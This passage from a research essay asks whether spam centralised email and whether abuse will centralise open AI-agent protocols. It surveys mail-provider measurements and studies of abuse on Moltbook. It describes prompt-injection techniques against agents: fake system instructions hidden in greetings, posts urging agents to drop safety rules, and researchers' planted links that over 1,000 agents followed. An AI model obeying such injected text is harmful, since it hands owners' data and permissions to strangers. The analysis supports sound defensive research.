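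Even a well-governed standard may not keep the market open. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) gives the example of Android, Google's open-source phone software. Phone makers that wanted Google's maps or app store had to preinstall all of Google's apps. The article describes a similar risk with agents that run on a model company's own servers. A request to the company's search tool barely travels, while a request to an outsider's MCP tool has to cross the internet and come back, so developers may drift towards the company's tools because they are faster. *Going Headless?* (2026) adds that even with open protocols, whoever runs the customer's agent can change which outside services it tries first, so a service may not keep its economic position even though its interface is portable.

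So the same protocol could support two different markets. In a closed market, a company with many users gives them an assistant that deals only with sellers the company has approved, much as an app store does. The company can screen out frauds and perhaps compensate users for mistakes, and it can also charge sellers for access. In an open market, any assistant can deal with any seller's agent, as any browser can open any website. Meta took a step towards the closed kind in March 2025, when it launched free business agents that only users of its own platforms could reach.

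Platforms have begun to refuse outside agents. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, reports that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents" and that Amazon has repeatedly tightened its rules against AI crawlers and agents. Platforms don't need widespread abuse to justify these restrictions. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), existing laws and terms of service give them almost unlimited discretion to block agents.

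One such refusal reached court in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon for its user. Chaffer sets out both sides in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal. Amazon alleged that Comet passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser, got around blocks and exposed customers' data to attackers. Perplexity replied that Comet acted for customers who had authorised it, and that Amazon wanted to keep control.

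Chaffer accepts that agents must identify themselves but doesn't think the platform has to own the identification system. He would let the user decide on whose behalf an agent acts and the platform decide where it may act. Each agent would carry credentials that work everywhere and show who it is, who authorised it and within what limits. He calls these "Know Your Agent" standards, after the identity checks banks run on customers. Chaffer prefers open protocols and so shares the hopes of the design view, but he belongs here because he thinks lawsuits, standards and platform policies are settling the matter now, often with little public debate.

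### Open networks can resist abuse by design

In *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026) see too few shared standards as the main danger. If every company uses its own message format and login system, an independent developer must build a separate connection to each, and agents end up on a few central platforms.

Sharma and colleagues propose a small common core for agent protocols. Agents would exchange messages as ordinary web requests, keep track of a conversation the way websites do, publish a document explaining how to talk to them, and describe their abilities at a known address where search engines can find them. Adding these parts to A2A and two other protocols took about 200 lines of code each. The overhead of an A2A request rose from 9.17 to 10.4 milliseconds, which hardly matters next to the 3.3 seconds the model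 takes to write its answer.

Some people would rather wait and let the best protocol win. Sharma and colleagues answer that dominant products often win without being open, as messaging apps did. They also argue that shared standards are safer because many more people examine them. That is a good argument for encryption and login systems, where examination turns up flaws that engineers can fix, but a weaker one for abuse. People knew that SMTP didn't check senders, and the hard part was getting a fix adopted. The paper cites SMTP as a success for minimal standards and doesn't discuss spam.

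A2A, like email, provides no way to find strangers. *Agents Need a Public Square*, an article from the AI Disclosures Project, addresses this gap. According to the article, what appears to be the largest A2A registry lists only 100 publicly accessible agents, compared with about 3,000 remote MCP servers in a similar catalogue. The article proposes that agents broadcast requests to the whole network. For example, an agent could ask for a ticket to Miami under $300, and interested sellers would reply.

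The article describes its author's prototype on Nostr, a social media protocol in which a user's identity is a pair of cryptographic keys instead of an account on a server. Posts travel through many servers called relays. A relay can block a user, but that user's followers can get the posts from another relay, so no single operator can ban anyone from the network. This protects users from overbearing operators, but it also protects swindlers. The article concedes that attackers could broadcast too, and that a network full of agents would be a large target for prompt injection. It cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as proof.

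De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, deal with dishonest strangers more directly. They note that A2A operates inside organisations and assumes that client and server trust each other. Their draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain is meant to let agents find and hire one another "without pre-existing trust", using public registries of identities, feedback and checks on completed work. The protection is meant to grow with the stakes, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis. According to a later version from Ethereum, Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. That version describes the standard's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, with other people expected to build systems for deciding which reviewers to believe.

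How early these protections become compulsory may matter more than which ones engineers choose. *Agent-OSI* (2026), another proposal for decentralised agents, proposes replacing trust in a platform with checks on the other party. It recommends a "deploy-now, harden-later" path, with light evidence at first and stronger verification as the network matures. Email followed the same path by accident, and receivers then waited years before they could insist on authentication. A2A's public network is small, so a new requirement would inconvenience very few people now, but it would inconvenience more if the protocol succeeds.

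### Where the views part

The three views disagree about why email became concentrated among a few providers. If small operators gave up because they couldn't keep spam out or get their own mail delivered, that supports the abuse view. The interests view explains email better if people moved to Gmail because it was free and convenient, and would have done so without spam. Lopp argues that spam did its damage through the remedy operators chose, which supports the design view because agent developers could choose a different one.

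Even if spam did centralise email, agents may face a different kind of abuse. Spam filters improve as they process more messages, so a company that sees billions of them has an advantage against anyone who sends the same junk to millions of people. If agent abuse also comes in bulk, large companies will again be best placed to recognise it, which would support the abuse view. Prompt injection may work differently, because one well-made message can do serious harm. Limiting what the receiving agent may do could contain that harm without anyone else's data, which would support the design view. If such limits fail, owners may block strangers altogether, making agent protocols more closed than email has ever been.

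Defences built to stop spam may already be shutting out harmless agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Schneier printed a message whose sender claimed to be an AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said that CAPTCHAs, the reputation of its network address and rules about account age had stopped it, but identity checks never had. It also said that it always disclosed that it was an AI, yet websites treated it just like a bot that hid the fact. This is one anecdote, and Schneier isn't sure how autonomous the sender was.

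The design view also needs a way to keep reputation records accurate when an owner can replace a disgraced agent with a new one. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), proposed countermeasures aren't yet in use across the open web. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) estimates that faking a reputation under ERC-8004 can cost as little as $0.0027. If nobody can make fakes expensive without a central authority, companies with private data about their users will probably take over tracking reputation, as they did in email. The abuse view would then look right about the mechanism. If public records can resist fakes, a small operator could screen strangers about as well as a large one.

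Godin and Lopp would both rather make senders pay. A charge works only if it is more than an abuser earns per message and less than the message is worth to an honest sender. Suppose a scam brings in $50 from one request in 10,000. It earns half a cent per request, so a one-cent fee would make it unprofitable, and an honest client would hardly notice. A scam that takes $2,000 from one request in 1,000 earns $2 per request, and a fee high enough to stop it would also drive away many honest clients. If most abuse earns very little per request, a price could replace much of the filtering, which would support the design view. But if two or three companies end up processing the payments, they could become the new gatekeepers, much as the interests view would predict.

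The last dispute is about whether gatekeepers make agents safer. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that platforms have legitimate reasons to restrict agents, such as preventing fraud and protecting privacy, but notes that a blanket ban may also protect a platform from a new layer of intermediaries working for its users. If closed platforms stop attacks that open networks let through, users have a good reason to accept closure, and the abuse view is more convincing. If closed platforms are no safer, the commercial motive better explains why they restrict agents.

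Gamba and colleagues say their cases don't support the idea that good performance requires central control. Their best evidence is that uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more ads than Chrome's built-in filter. This result may not carry over to agents, because anyone can see an ad and add it to a public list, while spotting a dishonest agent may require private records of what it did to other people.

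A network could also have more than one gatekeeper. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, has proposed a format for lists of agents' signing keys. Anyone could write such a list and any website could import it, and the company hopes this will support many independent curators. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, is warier of its related plan for "signed agents", under which Cloudflare itself would approve the agents it considers trustworthy. The open format would favour the design view only if websites used other people's lists. If most of them imported Cloudflare's, an agent that Cloudflare left out would gain little from appearing on another.

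## Why email concentrated, and whether spam was the cause

The abuse view rests on the claim that spam caused email to concentrate among a few large providers. The concentration is fairly easy to check because the MX records that name each domain's mail server are public, but its cause is much harder to establish.

### Counting mail servers

Berezin runs a daily count of the mail providers used by the million most popular domains, about 659,000 of which have MX records. His program identifies providers by comparing the name of each domain's preferred mail server with about 310 known patterns. The share of these domains that ran their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on 18 July 2026. Some of the fall may reflect a change of data source, because the figures from before 2022 come from a different popularity list. On the 2026 date, Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains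 and Microsoft for 16.8%, or 38.6% together. The next company, the mail-filtering firm Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

A mail server's name can also hide who runs it. The server for gsipartners.com is named mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like the company's own machine, but its greeting to other servers identifies it as mx.google.com, and it presents Google's security certificate. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Who's Got Your Mail?* to explain why they checked greetings and certificates as well as names. Names alone gave the right provider for only 40% of 200 .com domains with unique server names. The combined method was right at least 97% of the time in every sample they checked by hand.

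Liu and colleagues followed 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the top million from June 2017 to June 2021. The self-hosted share fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Both figures are far below Berezin's, as one would expect if names make some Google customers look independent. But the share declined at a similar pace, by about 9% a year in this sample and about 7% a year in Berezin's. Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%.

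Google and Microsoft's combined share of domains grew by 1.3 percentage points a year within Liu and colleagues' fixed sample, which is a safer estimate than Berezin's figure of about two points a year. Berezin compared his own 38.6% with a count from Ruohonen (2020), *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery*, which found that about 24% of roughly 2.1 million domains had at least one mail server at either company in November 2019. But Liu and colleagues' figure was already 39.3% in June 2021, because the choice of domains affects the result more than the years between the counts.

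Counts of all domains, popular or not, look quite different. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) counted 30.3 million domains and found 12.0% at Google and 9.6% at Microsoft. The twenty largest providers had 47%, and smaller hosts and private servers had the other 53%. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and web hosting, resells Microsoft's mail under its own server names, and including it brings the three companies' combined share to about 26%. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) ranked providers using records of domain lookups from November 2020, and its figures for Google and Microsoft add up to 20%. The two data sets differ, but comparing them shows no sign that ordinary domains moved to Google and Microsoft in large numbers after 2020.

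| Count | Domains with MX records | Date | Google and Microsoft together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 93,538 that stayed popular | June 2017 | 34.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same domains | June 2021 | 39.3% |
| Ruohonen | About 2.1 million popular | November 2019 | About 24% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | About 65 million of all kinds | November 2020 | 20.0% |
| Rob | 30.3 million of all kinds | May 2026 | 21.6% |
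| Berezin | About 659,000 popular | July 2026 | 38.6% |

APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, gives Google a much higher share, 34% of all domains. It seems to count every mail server a domain lists, and Google's customers often list five. In the post's data, Google's most common server appears on 9.6 million of the 81 million domains with MX records, or 12%, the same as Rob's figure.

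### Domains, mailboxes and messages

These percentages are shares of domains, not of email users. Suppose a town has ten organisations with their own domains. Eight are shops with five mailboxes each, hosted by a local company. The other two are a hospital and a college with 980 mailboxes each, hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft then hosts 20% of the town's domains and 98% of its mailboxes. Personal accounts widen the gap between domain share and user share, since gmail.com counts as one domain however many people use it.

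Counting messages would give a third answer. One of those shops might send 50,000 order confirmations a month, more than the college's whole staff sends. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, an early study of email security, examined the server settings of a million popular domains and a year of connections to and from Gmail. It found that the top providers all encrypted and authenticated their mail, but many smaller servers had yet to adopt these practices. Someone who wrote mostly to Gmail users would rarely have encountered those servers.

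Counts of mailboxes are rarer and messier. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) examined addresses that people had published for use with the encryption system PGP. Google handled 19% of all these addresses and 31% of those that tests showed still worked. PGP users tend to be technical, so Google's share among the general public was probably higher. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* reports that three-quarters of American email users use Gmail, though many people have accounts with several providers. Web traffic can be a very misleading measure of email use. According to *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024), live.com and mail.ru drew 71% of visits to sites that the analytics company SimilarWeb classes as email. Gmail's share of those visits is therefore at most 29%, a low figure that probably arises because Gmail's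 web address is part of google.com and its visits are counted in another category.

An MX record shows only where a message goes first. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) infers that mail sent to Zoom goes to Proofpoint for filtering and then to Google, so a count of MX records would credit Zoom's mail to Proofpoint alone. Either company can block the message, so both matter to a sender worried about gatekeepers.

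A gatekeeper's power comes from its share of recipients, and by that measure email is far more concentrated than Rob's long tail suggests. Domain counts are more useful for studying causes, because each domain's owner chose where to receive mail.

### How spam could favour size

Large providers see more spam, which helps them recognise it. If a campaign reaches one mailbox in every 10,000, a provider with a billion mailboxes receives 100,000 copies. If 1% of recipients click "Report Spam", the provider gets 1,000 reports and can block the remaining copies. A firm with 500 mailboxes has a 95% chance of receiving no copy, and if one does arrive, the firm has nothing to compare it with. Gamba and colleagues describe the same advantage growing over time, as providers trained their filters on their customers' combined mail.

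Small operators also have trouble sending. A new server has no record, and a large provider's filter may treat that as suspicious. IBM describes OutVoice, a company with four employees whose messages landed in spam folders, some with phishing warnings. The only remedy its founder knew of was a Google form, which he compared to "screaming into the void". In a 2024 survey by Mailgun, which sells email-sending services, 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders. The survey covers senders in general, so it doesn't show that independent servers fare worse, but Berezin thinks they do. Berezin also thinks the problem reinforces itself, because as more mail moves to the big two, everyone else tunes their systems to suit those providers, which makes delivery harder for the remaining independents.

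Both pressures are real, but a firm can respond to either without moving its mailboxes. A firm that receives too much spam can point its MX record at a filtering company, which removes the spam and passes the rest on to the firm's own server. Liu and colleagues found these companies gaining customers among both popular and ordinary domains. A firm whose own messages don't reach recipients can hire a company to send them and still receive mail on its own server. So spam explains the growth of large filtering and sending companies more directly than it explains the growth of Gmail and Microsoft 365. But buying these services separately takes effort, and a firm already paying for a filter may decide to buy everything from one supplier.

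### Bundles, labour and the web

Spam could not have driven most small businesses off their own mail servers, because they never had one. In June 2021, only 1,836 of the 580,537 .com domains in Liu and colleagues' random sample, about 0.3%, ran their own. GoDaddy handled mail for by far the largest share. Rob explains the long tail similarly, saying that a shop buys a domain and a website, and the mailboxes come with the package.

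However, bundled hosting spreads mail over many companies, so it can't by itself explain why Google and Microsoft grew. In Liu and colleagues' sample, the hosting companies lost share or kept the same share while those two gained. Google and Microsoft also sell mail, documents and calendars in one subscription, which an office could easily choose without thinking about spam.

Another possible reason email concentrated is the work of keeping up with its standards. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 481 published internet standards documents related to email, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. To test which providers were keeping up, they set up eleven email addresses, most of which could receive mail only from servers with particular features or settings. Volunteers sent messages to all eleven from 436 providers, most of them small. The small providers did about as well as the large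 ones. For example, 44% of the small providers could deliver over IPv6, the newer system of network addresses, compared with 5 of 13 large providers.

This shows that a small operator can manage the technical work, but the volunteers came largely from network engineers' mailing lists and social media. The sample also left out people who had found the work too much and moved to Gmail, since they no longer had a server to test.

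Some of that work exists only because of spam, so it is hard to treat labour as a rival cause. Operators need SPF, DKIM and DMARC records mainly because of forgery and junk, though IPv6 and backup servers would take work anyway. The simple defences also have limits. In Holzbauer and colleagues' tests, greylisting cut spam by 37% and blocked almost no legitimate providers. Requiring an encrypted connection cut it by about two-thirds, but would have refused mail from 10% of the ordinary providers. APNIC's post cites both the difficulty of fighting spam and the growth in traffic as reasons to pay someone else.

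Web hosting offers a rough comparison, because websites have concentrated too and spam filters had nothing to do with it. Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, studied the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries. Their score for concentration is

S = Σ(aᵢ / C)² − 1 / C

where aᵢ is the number of sites that provider i serves and C is the total number of sites. Ten equal providers would score about 0.1, and a single provider almost 1. The average country scored 0.143 for hosting and 0.138 for the servers that answer domain name queries. Berezin's shares for email give roughly 0.08, nearly all of it from Google and Microsoft (0.218² + 0.168² = 0.076). By this measure the web became more concentrated than email without any help from spam.

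Email, however, is more concentrated than domain name service. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) used the same popularity ranking as Berezin's recent figures and found that the ten largest domain name providers together served an average of 30% of the million domains. Google and Microsoft alone have a larger share than that in email. The web shows that services can concentrate without spam, but spam may still have made email more concentrated than it would otherwise have been.

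The web faces abuse too. Cloudflare was the largest host in every country that Akiwate and colleagues studied except Japan, and many websites use it for protection against traffic floods meant to knock them offline. A large network can absorb such a flood better than a small one. Abuse could therefore explain part of the web's concentration as well, on the broader argument that many kinds of attack give large providers an advantage.

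### Evidence that would separate the causes

Evidence about timing would help most in judging whether spam caused email to concentrate. Spam grew from a small part of all mail to most of it during the 2000s, and if it drove people off their own servers, many should have left then. Berezin's data series starts in 2016 and Liu and colleagues' in 2017, long after the big providers had learned to filter most spam. Archived MX records from around 2000 to 2010 could show whether the main shift to those providers happened while spam was growing.

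The decline in self-hosting since 2016 needs a different explanation, either convenience or the harsher treatment of unknown senders. If harsher treatment matters, self-hosting should have fallen faster after Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules took effect. Berezin reports a drop of half a point in the thirty days before July 2026, compared with an average of less than 0.2 points a month over the decade. That is consistent with an effect from harsher treatment, but a single month is very weak evidence.

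Comparing how each domain receives mail with how it sends mail would also help, because an owner with a delivery problem can outsource sending and leave the MX record unchanged, while an owner tired of maintenance is more likely to move everything at once. Berezin collects MX records for receiving and SPF records for sending, so his data could show which kind of move is more common.

Of the self-hosting domains in Liu and colleagues' sample that changed provider, a little more than a quarter went to Google or Microsoft. The rest chose smaller providers or had no mail server that answered by 2021. If only the largest providers could filter spam acceptably, we would expect more of these domains to have chosen one. Toorop, in *Who is “really” running email?*, cites a study of Swiss, Estonian, French, Swedish and Slovak domains in which the top mail provider was always a local company. Yandex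 and Tencent also remain competitive in Russia and China. Brazil is a counterexample, with 65% of its popular domains at Google or Microsoft.

A provider evidently needs some scale to cope with spam, but much less than Google has. Spam therefore helps explain why few people run a server alone, but only weakly explains why these two companies in particular grew so large. The abuse view supports a prediction of a handful of gatekeepers for agents only if spam explains both.

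### Better inboxes, less say over filtering

The large providers' filters work, whatever made those providers large. Gamba and colleagues accept this and ask what else changed. In the early years, administrators argued over blocklists in public forums and sometimes in court, and any operator could join in. Some critics called the lists "digital redlining" because they blocked whole regions or internet providers along with the spammers. From about 2006, decisions about what to block moved into the large providers' own filters. These rely on private data, and the providers don't tell senders why a message failed.

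At about the same time, coordination moved to closed forums, mainly the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry group that discusses best practice for fighting abuse and getting mail delivered. M3AAWG restricts membership and keeps its proceedings private, so most of the senders its recommendations affect have no say there.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that users and other outsiders can organise a lasting challenge only if they can observe what they need to judge the system, have infrastructure that the dominant companies don't control, and can contest decisions through some formal procedure. They base this on this history and on their cases of ad blockers, recommendation feeds and automated financial advisers.

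| | Can outsiders observe enough? | Is there independent infrastructure? | Can outsiders contest decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | At first, until filters came to depend on private data | Yes, but it no longer settles whether mail arrives | At first, through open blocklists |
| Ad blockers | Yes, ads are visible on the page | On Firefox, but no longer fully on Chrome | Yes, anyone can copy and change the public lists |
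| Recommendation feeds | No | No | No |
| Robo-advisers | Partly, because regulation required it | No | Yes, through regulators |

The robo-adviser case shows how companies can keep their discretion under regulation. European rules that took effect in 2018 made firms disclose how they sorted customers by appetite for risk. Firms complied, then steered customers through the wording of questionnaires and the choice of default funds. Audits found that two firms could give the same customer the same risk label but substantially different investments.

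Gamba and colleagues leave open whether inboxes could have improved without outsiders losing their say. Secrecy helps because a spammer who can read a filter's rules can write around them. Ad blockers show that public rules can still work, although about 90% of the blocking rules on the main public list went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could last for weeks or months. A provider could keep its filter secret and still offer an appeals process that gives blocked senders a reason and a human review, so at least some of what senders lost seems unnecessary for keeping inboxes clean.

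It is also unclear how much M3AAWG matters. Gamba and colleagues say in one place that the forum sets the criteria for reaching inboxes, and in another that large providers set them in their own filters. If the second is right, opening the forum's meetings would change little. "Collapse" may also be too strong, because shared blocklists are still in use. Holzbauer and colleagues checked their unsolicited mail against four blocklists, two of them run by Spamhaus, and found 66% of the messages listed.

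Four cases can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is. Gamba and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of outcomes, from lasting community control to none at all, and used the same cases to derive and illustrate their three conditions. In email, the private filters and the closed forum arrived together, so we can't tell from that case which did more harm. They say that a technology whose users easily won back control, or kept it without the three conditions, would count against their account. Finding one would require searching many more histories, including some from outside the United States and Europe, where all four of their cases are set.

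## What abuse looks like where any agent can take part

Large providers' advantage in filtering email carries over to agents only if agent abuse also comes in bulk. The best evidence so far on whether it does comes from the early weeks of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. There is also some evidence from a handful of emails that agents sent to strangers and from demonstrated attacks.

### From attention to action

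A spam email wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. It does worse harm only when the reader acts on it, for example by paying a forged invoice, and most readers don't. A message to an agent usually has no human reader. It enters a program that may hold passwords, money and permission to act, and the model's output determines what the program does next.

Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, explains that an attacker who gets an agent to obey may inherit whatever permissions its owner gave it, such as access to an inbox, a calendar and files. The damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions as much as on the message. If an agent only looks up train times, a malicious message might make it give a wrong answer, but the same message could make an agent with a bank login send money to a thief.

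Security researchers call it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Such an agent can leak its owner's data to anyone whose text it obeys. Nolan (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that researchers had warned of this combination on Moltbook. An agent that answers strangers over A2A while using its owner's records would have it too.

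### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. Many of its agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and can use files and online accounts and run commands. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installed a file from Moltbook with instructions for the agent to fetch a checklist from the site's server at regular intervals and work through it. The interval was a few hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. On each visit the agent read the feed, sometimes commented or posted, and then stopped until the next visit.

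Anyone could therefore reach thousands of agents with one post, without knowing any of their addresses. The site's operator had even more control, because changing the checklist changed what every connected agent did on its next visit.

For a few days, outsiders could also have had much of that control. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company found the site's database open for anyone to read and change. It held 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million tokens, the codes that prove an agent's identity to the site. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the messages contained keys to other companies' services, and that Wiz's researchers confirmed they could edit live posts. An attacker could have added instructions to a popular post that agents were already reading, and checking the author's identity would not have revealed the change.

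*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every token before it returned on 3 February. Tran says Moltbook has since patched the hole. The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

### How much of it was abuse

Three research groups counted harmful material on Moltbook, and their figures differ widely. In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify posts as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched posts and comments for keywords and patterns typical of attacks. Zerhoudi and colleagues started from 44,376 posts that people had already labelled, then gave every other item the label of the examples it most resembled.

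| | Period in 2026 | What they classified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 posts | 18.28% toxic, manipulative or malicious; 1.48% malicious |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | About 4% attacks |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments, from a collection of 1.3 million posts | 27.6% toxic, manipulative or malicious; 7.2% malicious |

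Most of the 18.28% is manipulation, which makes up 12.88% of all posts and includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility towards humans. 10a Labs warns that this class may be too broad. Reviewers who checked about 400 of the model's labels disagreed most often with those in this class. The malicious class better indicates the danger to an agent's owner, and a security specialist also reviewed its posts by hand. It contains 3,378 posts, including financial scams, attempts to collect passwords and keys, and commands meant to run on the owner's computer. Some posts offered free access to an AI model through a stranger's server, which could then have read everything the agent sent.

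10a Labs also found two spam campaigns, both posted on 31 January by the same pair of accounts, which probably had one operator. One was ordinary spam that repeated a slogan 5,295 times, with 4,999 of the posts in a single minute. The other used spam to deliver prompt injection. It consisted of 1,884 friendly greetings containing text disguised as a system instruction, which told agents to upvote and follow. If 10a Labs classed all 7,179 of these posts as harmful, they make up about 17% of the harmful posts it found, and the harmful share would be 15.6% without them.

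Zhang and colleagues found 15,915 attacks. Of these, 31.9% were social engineering, which usually means tricking a person into doing something, and only 3.7% were prompt injection. The largest group, 61.5%, was "API injection", which seems to mean commands aimed at the interfaces programs use to reach online services. They consider social engineering more consequential. Their main examples are posts that use the language of freedom and awakening to urge agents to question their safety rules.

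The gap between social engineering and prompt injection depends partly on how attacks are labeled. If an agent drops a safety rule because a stranger told it to in a post, that also counts as prompt injection. Counts of prompt injection also vary with the search terms. The 3.7% comes to about 590 cases, but a separate scan by Zhang and colleagues found 5,105 matches for phrases meant to override an agent's instructions. Keyword searches can also pick up posts that only discuss or warn about attacks.

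The measured rate of abuse also varies with the period studied. Tran cites an assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours that flagged 506 prompt injections, most of them from one actor. Li gives the rate as 2.6% of content, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 590 cases are about 0.1% of posts and comments over nine days. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks of all kinds reached 20% of content on the second day before settling near 4%.

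Zerhoudi and colleagues found a malicious share nearly five times that of 10a Labs, probably for several reasons. Comments make up 84% of what they labelled, while 10a Labs looked only at posts. Their data also run into March, after cryptocurrency promotion had surged on the site. And their method classed 48% of all economic content as malicious, so it may have labelled some ordinary promotion as fraud.

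Both groups found abuse concentrated in a few accounts. Ten of the 30,528 authors in Zerhoudi and colleagues' labelled data produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items. Other agents gave almost no sign of which accounts to block, and the ten authors' posts and comments received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Gmail's reputation scores depend on people clicking "Report Spam", but Moltbook's agents rarely did anything equivalent.

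Votes were a poor guide in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts on average (309 against 51), and conclude that the site's ranking amplified attacks. But four posts, each with between 586,000 and 731,000 points, supplied more than half of the attack posts' total score. Without them, the attack posts' average would be 136 at most. Li identifies the accounts behind three of the four as part of a bot farm, so the scores may be weak evidence of what independent agents found persuasive.

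### People behind the accounts

Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents that people steered. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

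The measure can misclassify a fully automatic agent as a steered one. Suppose an agent posts every hour from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m., and its owner shuts the laptop for the night. Each day, there are eleven gaps of one hour between its posts and one gap of 13 hours. The average gap is 2 hours and the standard deviation is 3.3 hours, so the result is 1.7, well inside the human-influenced range. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during American and European business hours, so this error may have been common.

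Li checked the method against the restart on 3 February, when owners had to log their agents in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first. But Li found that 47.9% of the accounts active from 3 to 6 February were regular, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. The two explanations conflict, so the 54.8% figure is only a rough guide.

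The evidence that people *could* write the posts is stronger. A researcher at the security company Tenable posed as a bot in February and posted freely. A message to the main forum drew three immediate replies, all spam. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* points out that owners could also dictate a post word for word.

Li's evidence for a bot farm is also stronger than the evidence for the general classification. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost entirely on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, in 13.7% of all agents.

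An agent that obeys a malicious post does the same damage whether a person or a program wrote the post. Who wrote it matters more for predicting future abuse. Much of what happened on Moltbook looks like people sending old-fashioned spam to a new audience, and much less looks like agents deciding to attack one another.

### Whether agents obeyed

Counts of bad posts measure what agents were exposed to. 10a Labs did not try to measure how many agents followed the instructions in them. In Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, researchers at the security company did so by posting links to their own website and counting the visits. In less than a week, over 1,000 separate agent installations in more than 70 countries followed a link. The researchers deliberately did nothing beyond recording the visits.

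The researchers also tested different kinds of posts in a laboratory on models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet. According to The Decoder, the models mostly ignored crude prompt injection, but ordinary-looking stories about subjects that concern agents worked well. On the live site, other agents soon copied and spread versions of the researchers' posts.

Following a link is a small act that many owners would allow, and the test doesn't show that the same agents would have handed over a password. It is also unclear how many agents read the posts and ignored them. But the linked page, like the post, is text written by a stranger, so each visit would have given an attacker another chance to manipulate the agent.

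### From a website to a protocol

Moltbook's agents used the site's own interface, not A2A. One post could reach every agent that read the feed, whereas an A2A client contacts one server at a time, and the server can require credentials first. The rate of abuse on Moltbook therefore can't predict the rate on A2A. A bank's agent that deals only with firms under contract might see none. Moltbook does show how quickly people try scams, credential theft and prompt injection once agents with real permissions start reading strangers' text. An A2A agent that gives credentials to anyone who signs up would give attackers a similar opportunity.

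Moltbook also had an operator who could change the rules for everyone, which an open protocol lacks. On 8 February it limited new accounts to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of first-day actions then fell by 88%, from 33 to 4, almost entirely because new accounts made fewer comments.

From 25 February, the site required agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible, and at the same time it relaxed its guidance on whom to follow. Over the following week, daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because they coincided, but a maths puzzle is poorly suited to keeping out language models.

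Over A2A, a client that had used up its allowance with one company's agent could start afresh with the next.

### Agents that email strangers

Some agents now write to people by ordinary email. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes four such messages, sent between 31 August and 8 September 2026. One offered the founder of a software product a research brief on competitors for $20. In another, an agent that called itself a journalist asked the philosopher Toby Ord about agents that write to researchers for help or funding. Kgomo received a pitch that criticised the marketing of a publishing tool Kgomo was working on, named the tool's real competitors and offered a longer memo for a fee. All four senders disclosed that they were AI.

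Recipients can't tell whether these messages were spam. Spamhaus, the blocklist operator, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. The messages were unsolicited, but each agent may have written to ten people or ten thousand.

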